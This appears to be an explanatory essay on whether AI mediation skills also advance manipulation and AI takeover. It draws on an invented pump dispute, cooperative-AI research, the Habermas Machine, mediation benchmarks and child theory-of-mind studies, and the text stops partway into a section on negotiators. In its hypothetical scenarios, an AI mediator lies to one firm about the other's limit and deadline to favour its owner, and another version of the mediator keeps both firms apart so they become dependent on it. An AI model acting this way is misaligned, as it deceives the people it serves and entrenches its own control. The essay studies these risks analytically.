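# The shared skills behind AI mediation, manipulation and takeover

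## What mediators, manipulators and power-seekers do, and the claim that links them

AI mediation is the use of an AI system to help people, companies or states in conflict reach an agreement. The system may talk to each side in private, summarise their positions, suggest terms and carry messages between them. Many disputes end badly even though some settlement would have left every side better off. An AI mediator might find such settlements more often than people do, because it can read thousands of documents and talk to everyone at once.

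To bring two sides together, a mediator has to work out what they believe and want, predict how they will react, and influence them by talking. Someone who cheats people or gathers power over them seems to need the same abilities. Some researchers therefore worry that progress in AI mediation, and in AI coordination more generally, also advances AI manipulation and eventually makes it easier for an AI system to take control from people. If they are right, developers and funders who back mediation research are also unintentionally backing something dangerous. A small invented dispute helps to check the claim step by step.

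### One dispute, handled three ways

Alder, a pump maker, sold £1.5 million worth of pumps to Birch, which builds irrigation systems. Birch refused to pay because the pumps came late and some failed. Each firm's lawyers privately put Alder's chance of winning in court at one half, and a trial would cost each firm £150,000. Alder's outside option (what a party gets if there is no agreement) is therefore £750,000 minus £150,000, or £600,000. For Birch, a trial means an expected loss of £900,000. Any payment between £600,000 and £900,000 is better than a trial for both firms, and the £300,000 gap is the combined legal costs that a settlement would save. Neither firm knows the other's limit. Alder demands the full sum, Birch offers £300,000, and they agree to let an AI talk privately to both.

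Suppose first that the AI tries to broker a fair deal. It looks for the reasons behind each firm's position. Alder's demand comes largely from anger at being called a maker of shoddy goods, and Birch's offer is low because it wrongly believes that Alder is short of cash and will give in. The AI also learns that Birch needs sixty spare pumps before spring planting, which are worth £120,000 to it, and that Alder has sixty in a warehouse and could supply them at a cost of £20,000. The AI raises the spare pumps first because they give both firms a reason to come back for a second conversation, whereas Birch's director would take an opening price for Alder's bluff and leave. When it passes messages between the firms, it leaves out the insults, tells Birch plainly which failures Alder admits, and tells Alder, with Birch's permission, that Birch would go well above its public offer. The firms settle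 at £820,000 with the spare pumps included. Each ends up £200,000 better off than it would have been in court, and they go back to dealing with each other directly.

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), the sociologist Georg Simmel explained why the rewording works. When a non-partisan carries each side's claims to the other, the claims lose the passion that would have provoked a passionate reply. Each side also puts its case more soberly because it hopes to win the mediator over. Simmel added that this type of mediator tries to make himself unnecessary.

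Now suppose that the AI favours Birch, perhaps because Birch's parent company owns the AI's developer. It can still use what it learned about Alder, including Alder's floor and the finance director's dread of a trial before the end of the year. It tells Alder two lies, that Birch's board has set a ceiling of £630,000 and that the board will go to court on Friday. Alder takes the money and hands over the spare pumps, which leaves it £10,000 better off than a trial would have. Birch gains £390,000. The lies cost Alder £190,000 compared with the fair deal, but Alder sees only that the settlement beat a trial, so the outcome doesn't look like fraud. The AI could have achieved some of this by paltering, which means misleading Alder with statements that are each true.

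In the last version, the AI settles the dispute at £820,000 without lying about the price, then keeps the firms apart. It passes on all of Birch's doubts about quality and all of Alder's complaints about late payment, but leaves out the friendly remarks. It also offers to handle orders, delivery dates and future quarrels. After two years, neither firm employs anyone who talks to the other side, the AI holds all the records, and replacing it would cost each firm more than putting up with its terms.

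Simmel had names for these roles too. The third party who profits from a quarrel between two others is the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. The one who starts or feeds the quarrel in order to rule follows *divide et impera*, divide and rule. His example of ruling by suspicion was Venice, whose government rewarded informers so generously that no one could trust an acquaintance enough to plan a revolt. He also noticed that even honest mediators separate the people they connect. A well-meaning AI that stayed on for convenience might likewise leave Alder and Birch less able to manage without it.

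| Step | Brokering a fair deal | Cheating Alder | Making both firms dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding each firm's real limit | Shows whether a deal exists | Shows how little Alder will take | Shows what each would pay to keep the service |
| Finding what each firm believes about the other | Identifies mistakes to correct | Identifies a lie that Alder will credit | Identifies a suspicion that will last |
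| Predicting reactions | Which order of offers keeps both talking | Which deadline makes Alder sign | Which favours make a firm stop doing the work itself |
| Choosing words | Messages that each side can hear | Messages that frighten Alder | Messages that keep the firms cool towards each other |
| Spotting extra value, such as the spare pumps | Both share it | Birch takes nearly all of it | It wins both firms' trust |
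| Keeping a misleading story consistent | Not needed | Needed until Alder stops checking | Needed for as long as the firms might compare notes |
| Staying in the middle after the deal | Not needed | Not needed | The source of the power |

The first five steps appear in every column, but the last two do not. Those two are separate skills, and an honest broker gets no practice at concealment or at keeping two incompatible accounts believable while people check them. The overlap is therefore large but incomplete, even in an example invented to show it, and an invented example can't establish how far real AI systems follow the pattern.

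### Terms

Mediation is helping two or more parties reach an agreement that each accepts, without the power to impose one. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on settlements of international commercial disputes, likewise describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". In a United Nations lecture on the convention, Morris-Sharma contrasted this with arbitration, in which the third party decides and the disputants must accept the decision. Because mediators lack this authority, mediation is an especially clean test of the worry about shared skills. A judge can order Birch to pay, but a mediator has to rely on understanding the firms and talking to them, which are the abilities in question.

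Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement, usually in a way they would object to if they saw it. Philosophers disagree about where its boundaries lie, and one version of the invented case is hard to classify. In the version that ends in dependence, the AI may pass on only accurate remarks and mislead people only through its choice of which ones to pass on. The false ceiling of £630,000 is clearly manipulation.

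Takeover means that an AI system, or a small group using one, gains lasting control over society without its consent. Two firms that cannot do without their go-between are far from that, but they show one way influence can turn into control, on a scale small enough that it doesn't require military force or control of power stations.

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, or when someone makes it try. Its propensity is what it tends to do when left to its training and instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among people and AI systems, uses this distinction in its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. In the three versions of the dispute, the AI has the same capabilities but three different propensities. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped to found the Foundation, said in an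 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that today's chatbots seem nice, but that niceness is a disposition, and how skilled they are at solving cooperation problems is an open question. He expects niceness and cooperative skill to diverge in practice, since a firm that sends an AI to bargain for it will want a faithful delegate more than a nice one.

The distinction also complicates testing. An AI that never deceives anyone during an evaluation may be unable to deceive or merely disinclined to, and the two possibilities call for different precautions.

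### The shared-skills argument

The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Mediating well requires modelling people's minds, planning around their reactions, and persuading them.
2. Manipulation and takeover require the same three abilities.
3. Ability gained in one of these uses carries over to the other.
4. Nothing in the ability fixes its use.

The conclusion is that AI coordination skill cannot grow without takeover skill growing too.

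The argument depends mostly on the claim that ability carries over from one activity to another. Two activities can require the same general abilities even though practice at one does little for the other. Surgeons and pickpockets both need steady hands and a fine sense of touch, for example, but years of surgery do not teach anyone to pick pockets. Whether ability carries over between mediation and manipulation is a question for experiment.

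The premise that an ability does not determine how it is used implies that someone who understands people well will not necessarily treat them well. Simmel wrote that when people are close or alike, knowing each other's circumstances and being able to enter into each other's feelings is the basis of their relationship, and also lets them inflict the deepest wounds on each other when they fall out. The argument's conclusion is about what an AI could do and is a poor guide to what it will do. Developers may still be able to train an AI so that it reliably declines to cheat Alder.

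Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion goes too far in two ways. First, it covers every gain in coordination skill, while the premises cover only gains in the three named abilities. The AI in the pump dispute might become a better broker by learning more contract law, or by proving to both firms that it keeps their confidences, and neither improvement would help it much to cheat them. Second, improving an ability that takeover requires may not bring an AI closer to takeover if something else is holding it back. Takeover surely requires more than understanding and persuasion, and an AI with no access to money, computers or weapons may get no closer to control by becoming more persuasive. The premises therefore support only the narrower claim that gains in modelling minds, planning around reactions and persuading can be used for harm as well as for help. That is enough to justify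 caution, but it leaves room for coordination skill to grow in safer ways.

### Four readings of "the same skill"

The claim that mediation and manipulation draw on "the same skill" can mean different things, and different evidence would disprove each one.

The strongest version of the claim is that mediation and manipulation are the same ability put to different uses. If that is true, the shared-skills conclusion follows directly. This version would be refuted by a person or an AI that mediated well but manipulated badly, or the reverse, on tasks of similar difficulty and while trying hard at both. The effort condition is essential because an AI trained to refuse deception would do badly at manipulation tasks even if its underlying ability were intact.

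A more modest reading is that mediation and manipulation share a component, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and predict their behaviour from them. Each also has parts of its own, such as concealment for manipulation and a grasp of fair division for mediation. Researchers could test this reading by strengthening or weakening the supposed shared component in an AI and measuring the effect on both activities. If impairing the AI's tracking of beliefs made its mediation collapse but left its manipulation unchanged, manipulation would not depend on that component, and the reading would be wrong. If the reading survives, the conclusion holds only for gains in the shared component, and developers could safely improve the parts specific to mediation.

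On the common-cause reading, mediation and manipulation have no special link. They may improve together across generations of AI models because the models are becoming more capable at everything, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he expects some cooperative skill as a by-product of almost any way of developing AI. Comparing models of equal general ability would test this reading. If the better mediators among them are still the better manipulators, general ability cannot be the whole explanation. If the link disappears, that supports the common-cause reading and undercuts the shared-skills conclusion, since training aimed at mediation would add no danger beyond what general progress was already adding.

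The last possible link is transfer in training, meaning that teaching a model to mediate makes it better at manipulating. To test this, researchers would train one copy of a model on mediation and another for just as long on something unrelated, then compare how well the two manipulate people. If the copy trained on mediation does no better, that kind of training produced no transfer, and one solid result like this would refute the shared-skills conclusion, which allows no exceptions. A positive result would show transfer only for the training method used. Transfer might also be stronger in one direction than the other. Dafoe noted in the same interview that reading poetry makes a language model better at philosophy, so skills can transfer between distant subjects, but he also thought that a coding model might manage without most of its knowledge of history.

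These readings are partly compatible. A shared component is one obvious reason transfer might happen, and general ability could improve every skill at once. A correlation between mediation and manipulation scores fits all four readings, so a developer can learn very little from it alone about what mediation training will do.

### Where the claim comes from

The AI version of the claim dates from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which made it cautiously. The paper proposed a field of research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It listed four key capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. A section on downsides gives a coercive use for each. Understanding other agents reveals a target's weaknesses. An agent that learns to communicate where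 interests conflict must learn to send messages that others take as honest and to tell honesty from deception, and both skills help a coercer. The ability to make commitments makes both threats and promises credible. Knowledge of how to design institutions can be used to secure obedience, or to help a narrow group bend institutions to its own interests.

They defined coercion as getting something from another through threats or force, so the agent they mainly described was closer to an extortionist than to a dishonest broker, although they named deception as an example of a coercive capability. They wrote that many cooperative capabilities *may* also be useful for coercion and that agents may learn coercive skill as a by-product. This is a cautious version of the transfer reading, much weaker than the claim that every gain in coordination skill carries some danger.

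Two further reasons to expect entanglement have less to do with the skills themselves. First, cooperation often depends on punishment, as when each party to a contract accepts penalties for breaking it. Second, rivalry between groups is a powerful way to teach cooperation within them, so Dafoe and colleagues suspected that the training that best builds cooperative skill may also build skill in coercion and competition. If so, part of the problem comes from the training, and different training might ease it.

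They still thought the research worth doing because they hypothesized that large, widely distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to be good on balance. One of their reasons was that gains in coercive skill cancel out when everyone has them, just as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperation add up. The pump dispute shows why wide distribution matters. If the mediator improves but Alder gets no better at seeing through it, the gains in coercive skill don't cancel out. Alder would need an adviser as skilled as the mediator.

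Manipulation became a central concern in March 2022, at a seminar the Foundation hosted. Clifton and Martin (2022), in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, pointed out that understanding other agents can make it easier to deceive and manipulate them. They urged the Foundation to concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and to avoid dangerously dual-use ones, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends. They called the aim "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and presented early work on how to define and measure it. Their proposal makes sense only if the shared-skills conclusion is false in at least some cases, because if every coordination skill grew in step with a harmful one, there would be no safer skills to prioritise.

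*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's current course for newcomers to the field, connects the ability to influence others with loss of control over AI. It teaches that essentially all capabilities that give such influence are dual-use, including commitment, theory of mind, sanctioning (punishing those who break a norm) and opponent shaping (influencing how another agent learns and behaves). A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want from it, would be much more dangerous if it were also strong in these capabilities. The course recommends differential progress, which means advancing beneficial abilities faster than the harmful ones they are related to, much as it is better to have seat belts before fast cars. According to the course, nobody yet has a clear answer to how this would work in cooperative AI. In practice, researchers weigh the risks each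 time they choose a direction or decide whether to publish.

People who broadly accept the dual-use point draw opposite lessons from it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the choice is between an advanced AI that is superhuman at something like materials science but an amateur at dealing with others, and one that is good at cooperating but weaker at science. Some safety researchers prefer the first kind because they think people could manage it without being outwitted, and Dafoe named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as forceful defenders of that view. Dafoe himself favors developing cooperative skill early, since he expects rapid technological change to cause disruption that societies can handle only if they cooperate better. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, as he reads them, agree that cooperation among AI systems matters greatly but expect it to emerge as a by-product, without special investment.

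The Foundation has left the central question open. In its call for proposals, it invites theoretical and empirical work on how far the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible, and it favors definitions and metrics that can tell desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones.

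## Mediation by people and by AI

The pump dispute, which made the first premise of the shared-skills argument look obvious, was an invented example. Human mediators do several jobs, and not all of them need the three skills of modelling minds, planning around reactions and persuading. The best-tested AI mediator needs surprisingly little of these skills.

### Three jobs a mediator can do

In the 1980s the political scientists Saadia Touval and I. William Zartman described three roles that outsiders play when they mediate wars and other disputes between states. A communicator carries messages between parties who can't or won't talk to each other. A formulator proposes terms, or describes the dispute in a way that makes a deal seem possible. A manipulator uses its own resources to change what the parties stand to gain or lose, for example by paying for part of a settlement or threatening to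 withdraw support from a party that leaves the talks.

Jimmy Carter played all three roles at Camp David in 1978. Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt got on so badly that Carter soon kept them apart and carried proposals between them. His team wrote a single draft, asked each side what was wrong with it, and rewrote it about twenty times in thirteen days. The United States also promised to help Israel build two air bases to replace those it would give up in Sinai, and later gave both countries large amounts of aid.

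Touval and Zartman use "manipulator" for a mediator who changes the parties' incentives, which need not involve deceit. Begin knew what Washington was offering and could judge for himself whether it made up for leaving Sinai. In the shared-skills argument, manipulation works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. A mediator could do both by promising aid it had no intention of providing. Open leverage is closer to the coercion that Dafoe and colleagues described. If a mediator can punish refusal so severely that the parties are no longer free to refuse, the process is no longer mediation.

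The roles draw on the three skills unequally. A communicator that only relays messages needs almost none of them, and a reliable telephone line between two enemies can do part of the job. It needs more skill when it chooses what to pass on and how to word it, as the broker in the pump dispute did when it left out the insults. A formulator needs to understand what each side cares about and to know the subject, such as desert airfields or pump repairs. Leverage comes mostly from having something to give or withhold, so an AI mediator that controls no money and commands nobody can only be a communicator and a formulator.

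### Bluffing in private meetings

Mediators in commercial disputes often meet each side alone, in a caucus. People admit things there that they would never say in front of the other side, so the mediator ends up knowing more than either side. Suppose Birch has offered £700,000 and has told the mediator in confidence that it could pay £850,000. Alder's director asks whether Birch would pay more. The mediator can decline to answer. It can palter, which means misleading someone with a true statement, by replying that Birch found it hard to get this far. Or it can lie and say that Birch has reached its limit.

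Practitioners disagree about how much of this is legitimate. In the 1990s, the American mediator Robert Benjamin compared mediators to the trickster of folklore, who gets people unstuck by guile. John Cooley went further in *Mediation Magic* (1997). He argued that some deception is inherent in the caucus, because parties who agree to private meetings know that each will hear a partial account. He also argued that the profession should work out which deceptions are acceptable.

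The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, take the opposite position and forbid mediators to knowingly misrepresent any material fact. The case for the rule is that a party misled by the mediator about the other side's position has not really chosen the settlement, and the secrecy of the caucus stops them from finding out. People can still dispute whether a bargaining limit is a material fact. In 2006 the American Bar Association concluded that lawyers who understate what their clients would accept are usually not making false statements of material fact, even in a caucused mediation. But that opinion covers the parties' lawyers, whom everyone expects to take sides.

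If Cooley is right, mediation and manipulation overlap more than the pump dispute suggested, because keeping two accounts consistent becomes part of a mediator's ordinary work. If the Standards are right, a mediator can do the job well without bluffing. One reason to think so is that Alder has little cause to believe "that's their limit" from a mediator who wants a settlement whatever the terms. Formal models of biased mediators analyze this same problem. The ethical debate does not establish whether mediators who bluff settle more disputes than those who don't.

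### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes it as a caucus mediator, because it deals with each person privately and the participants never talk to one another.

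1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions averaged 65 words.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, perhaps 32, each trying to express something that the whole group could endorse.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, takes one member's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate. Doing this for everyone yields a predicted ranking for each member.
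4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and picks out the statements that should do best.
5. The members see several statements, rank them for real, and write private critiques of the winner.
6. The program goes through the same steps again with the critiques added. The members rank the revised statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

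The fourth step holds an election using the reward model's predicted rankings, before anyone votes. Suppose a group of five is considering three statements. Statement A would lower the voting age at once, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would leave it alone. The model predicts that two members rank them A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If only first choices counted, B would come last. The Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, instead compares the statements in pairs. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

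Both models began as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the other, the reward model, on the rankings those participants gave. By removing parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. The reward model also predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model that had not been trained for the task.

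### What happened when people used it

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the system's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also rated the system's statements higher for quality and endorsed them more strongly. The system's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length.

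The margin is modest, and the comparison was limited. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some coaching, and they had no round of critiques to work with. They did only the formulator's job, and only in writing. A professional who could have asked the group questions might have done better. The comparison shows that the machine drafts acceptable statements slightly better than motivated amateurs, and in seconds rather than minutes.

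The critiques helped. Across three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it more only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which a version of the system that had never seen the critiques wrote some of the revised statements. The groups ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

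To measure division, the researchers took the share of a group that agreed with a position and subtracted the share that disagreed. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores zero. Groups were less divided after using the machine, and support for the majority position grew. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population.

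The results on minority views are mixed. The researchers turned the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and used these to estimate how much each opinion had influenced the group statement. Minority opinions influenced the first statements roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and had more influence than that after the critiques. But outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in whether they included the minority view.

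The change in opinion matters for the shared-skills argument because it looks like persuasion. But nobody trained the system to change minds, and Tessler and colleagues found no link between the slant of its statements and the direction in which people moved. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that views shifted towards the majority even in groups where the human's statement had won, so the cause may be the private format or learning what the others think. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing people a ready-made consensus may be "leading the witness".

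An AI can also improve a conversation without changing anyone's opinions on the subject. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant did the communicator's job of rewording. It gave one person in a divisive online conversation suggested wordings for their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy stayed the same.

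### Predicting agreement is a narrow way to model people

The Habermas Machine models people in only one respect. Its reward model estimates how much the writer of one text would agree with another text, much as a film service estimates how a viewer would rate a film. That task does not require it to work out why someone holds a view, what they wrongly believe, or what they think of the other members. In the pump dispute, the system might have found wording that both firms would sign without needing to identify Birch's mistaken belief that Alder was short of cash.

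Its planning is just as limited. It looks only one step ahead, predicting the reaction to each statement and picking the best one. It never decides when to speak, what to ask, or which subject to raise first. The language model that drafts the statements may do something more sophisticated internally, which the experiments can't rule out. Still, a system with a limited grasp of people and almost no planning did a useful part of a mediator's work, so the first premise is too strong if it covers every kind of mediation. The premise is more plausible for live disputes where people are angry and hiding things.

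Even predicting someone's opinion is difficult. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, using notes from earlier interviews. The opinions agents wrote from these notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that a model with too little information about a person falls back on its own defaults. A mediator that did this would misjudge people even if it described their views fluently.

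### What its builders worry about

The team described the system's weaknesses in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025). The process is fair only if the reward model is equally accurate for everyone. It may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English or whose views were rare in its training data, in which case the simulated election misrepresents their preferences. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the model's predictions about them and let them make corrections.

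The experiments used groups of at most five people, small enough for human mediators to compete with the AI. With thousands of people, a system optimized only for endorsement might produce short, bland statements that say little, an example of the wider risk of rewarding approval. Such statements would also be hard to check, because a reader would have to go through thousands of opinions to find out whether the model had invented any. Tessler and colleagues propose building agreement in layers. With a thousand residents, the system would find common ground at each of 100 virtual tables of ten, then among groups of ten tables, and then among those groups. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level.

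The remaining worries are about manipulation, by users and by AI. The system assumes that people write what they really think, but repeat users might learn to misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. An AI could also coach people to express their views before the group meets, but the team warns that the rapport this builds brings added risks of manipulation. The design they tested avoids most of that danger because it never converses with anyone. It also does little to build the trust between participants that settling a bitter conflict may require.

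### Tests in live conversation

Four newer studies are closer to ordinary mediation, in which someone steps into a quarrel as it unfolds. In all four, language models play the people in conflict.

The most demanding benchmark is *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026). It uses AI agents to find real public disputes in eight areas, from healthcare to international relations, and turn them into scenarios with parties, topics and options. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties. The researchers kept only the 40 scenarios that ended in deadlock in all three runs without a mediator. They then varied each one, for instance by making the parties more emotional, adding a third party, or lengthening the history of the quarrel. Each party has priorities and a fallback if the talks fail, which the mediator cannot see and must infer from the conversation. At every turn, the mediator decides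 whether to speak and what to say.

The main measure, consensus gain, is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes. If the parties would reach an agreement score of 0.4 on their own and reach 0.6 with help, the mediator has closed 0.2 of a gap of 0.6, a gain of 33%. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4%, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, averaged 15.7%. Average gains across the models ranged from 16.6% in disputes inside organisations to 41.3% in buying and selling disputes. All the models did worse when the parties were competitive or too ready to give way. Two of the quickest models to intervene were among the least useful, because they spoke often but had little effect.

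None of the eight was a leading model when the study came out in June 2026. Six were open models and the other two were the small versions of their makers' products, so a third of the gap is not an upper limit on what AI can do. Comparing the models helps test the common-cause reading, which attributes everything to general ability. The larger Qwen model gained almost twice as much as the smaller one, but size was a poor guide to performance across families. Nemotron-3-120B did no better overall than the much smaller Gemma-4-26B. With only eight models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the skill of mediating is separate from general ability.

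*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the parties. It compared no mediator, a simple one, and a "socially intelligent" one told to look for misunderstandings, emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures before choosing a strategy. It measured how much agreement rose between the first and last ten turns. When the parties were competitive, agreement rose by 10.65% with the socially intelligent mediator, 7.01% with the simple one and 6.83% with none. When the parties were avoiding conflict, both mediators did worse than none (13.25% and 14.31%, against 17.49%). Under neutral instructions, the mediators made almost no difference.

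The AI judge's scores for how well the mediator had addressed the underlying problem also had almost no correlation (0.01) with the immediate change in agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediation sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. Another possibility is that the judge gave high scores to messages that merely sounded insightful.

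*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 737 hostile Reddit threads. The models had to judge each thread, by identifying unfair claims and the points where tempers rose, and steer it, by writing a message to calm things down. An AI judge scored the answers against principles written for each thread and checked by people. Models that judged well also steered well, but a shared component and general ability would explain this equally well. The models also differed little, with all average scores between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. In simulated replies, mediation seemed to reduce hostile words and exclamation marks but hardly affected how argumentative people were. The models' messages were longer and harder to read than those of human mediators, and they asked fewer questions. Asking fewer questions matters because that is how mediators usually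 find out what people want.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated over 14,000 mediations based on 330 Chinese civil cases, varying the disputants more than the mediator. All parties accepted the settlement in 82% of cases by default, in 29% when one party was told to compete, and in 11% when all were. The parties' attitude therefore mattered a great deal, but the study did not measure how much the mediator's social skill added. It did test the mediator's legal knowledge. From memory, GPT-4o-mini cited about 6% of the laws that experts had listed for a case, and with a search tool it cited up to 19%. Better citations make a mediator more useful but do not help it deceive anyone.

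| Study | Who plays the disputants | Modelling minds | Planning around reactions | Persuading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | People | Predicts agreement with a statement | One step ahead | Not a goal, though views shifted |
| Yun and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Must infer hidden priorities | Must choose when to speak, over as many as 100 turns | Needed to move the parties |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Must spot misunderstandings and emotions | Must choose when and how to intervene | Needed to move the parties |
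| Li and colleagues | Small language models | Must judge what set people off | Very little, with a single message | A calming message |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Parties state their claims, and the mediator receives the facts | Five rounds of bargaining by default | Proposing and defending a settlement |

In the studies that exercise all three skills, language models play the disputants. Their attitudes come from a line or two of instructions, which is why changing the instructions could take the settlement rate from 82% to 11%. They have no money or reputation at stake, and nobody checks a year later whether the deal held. They may also find the same phrases convincing as the mediator does, since both are language models with similar training. In the SoCRATES study, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the disputants, scored the outcomes, and was one of the eight mediators. The scoring agreed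 closely with that of two human experts, with a correlation of 0.82. That supports the study's measure of agreement between simulated parties, but it can't show that real people would have changed their positions in the same way.

Simulations can still show that a mediator fails to work out what a party wants, because the researchers wrote down those wants and can check the mediator's conclusions against them. Success is harder to interpret. A mediator that brings two language models to agreement has shown that it can influence language models, but the same words might not persuade a person, such as an angry supplier.

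## Theory of mind in people: help, lying and exploitation

Psychologists have directly studied what happens when one person understands another unusually well, which language models playing disputants can't show. Some psychologists have taught children about other people's minds, and others have told negotiators to think like their opponents.

### Teaching children about minds

Theory of mind develops in stages. At 18 months, toddlers understand that other people can have different tastes. In one experiment, an adult showed that she preferred broccoli to crackers and then asked them for food, and they gave her the broccoli. Children usually come to understand at four or five that someone can hold a false belief. In the standard test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it while she is away. Most three-year-olds expect her to look where the object is now.

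Three-year-olds also tend to be bad at lying. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether teaching children about other minds leads them to lie. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups, and an experimenter asked where it was and kept the sweet if she then chose the right cup. The study trained 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. The researchers randomly assigned them to six training sessions on mental states, including false-belief tests, or to six sessions on physical concepts. When the children played again, those who had learned about minds lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015).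 The effect lasted more than a month.

Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, the result can't be explained by brighter children being better at everything. They already wanted the sweet, so the training probably improved their ability to get it without changing their motives. The skill didn't have to transfer far, though, since false-belief tests and the hiding game both involve someone looking for an object in the wrong place. Ding's group later found that practice at deceiving in the game also improved children's theory of mind.

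The same kind of training can lead children to tell kind lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave Chinese schoolchildren bad presents, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and had the giver ask whether they liked them. The researchers then selected 66 children aged nine and ten who had answered truthfully. About half spent four sessions discussing what characters in stories thought and believed, while the rest discussed physical events. Two weeks later, the children who had discussed thoughts and beliefs averaged 0.81 out of 2 for telling a polite lie and keeping it up, compared with 0.21 for the others. After six months the difference was gone.

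This experiment is weaker than Ding's. Each group had one teacher for all its sessions, so a more engaging teacher could account for some of the gap. The training stories also included successful lies, such as a girl getting her friend off a swing by pretending that his mother wants him home. The children may have learned this kind of trick from the stories as well as gaining a better understanding of minds.

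Children can also use the same skill to help or to deceive when asked. In *Controlling the message*, 64 preschoolers saw that every block in a set made a toy work, then chose two blocks to show to a character who didn't know the rule. Half were asked to teach her and half to deceive her. The teachers tended to choose blocks that pointed to the true rule, and the deceivers chose blocks that suggested a narrower one. Every demonstration was accurate, so the deceivers were paltering, or misleading with the truth, at about age five.

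Outside these experiments, the link between theory of mind and lying is less consistent. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times at intervals of about four months. Children's understanding of what others want and know predicted how their lying developed, but their understanding of false beliefs, which Ding's training had emphasised, did not. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reviews mixed results, including a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind cheated less in a guessing game. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found a small but real association between theory of mind and lying. One of them found it about equally strong for selfish and kind lies.

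The association with helping is also small. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues) pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and kind or helpful behaviour. Theory of mind therefore accounts for less than 4% of the differences between children in how helpful they are. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) pooled 20 studies and found the same correlation with popularity. How well a child understands other people's minds is thus a weak predictor of whether the child will share or lie.

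### Negotiators who think like the other side

Adults already have theory of mind, so experimenters usually vary how much participants use it. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared perspective-taking (considering a situation from another person's point of view) with empathy (sharing or responding to their feelings).

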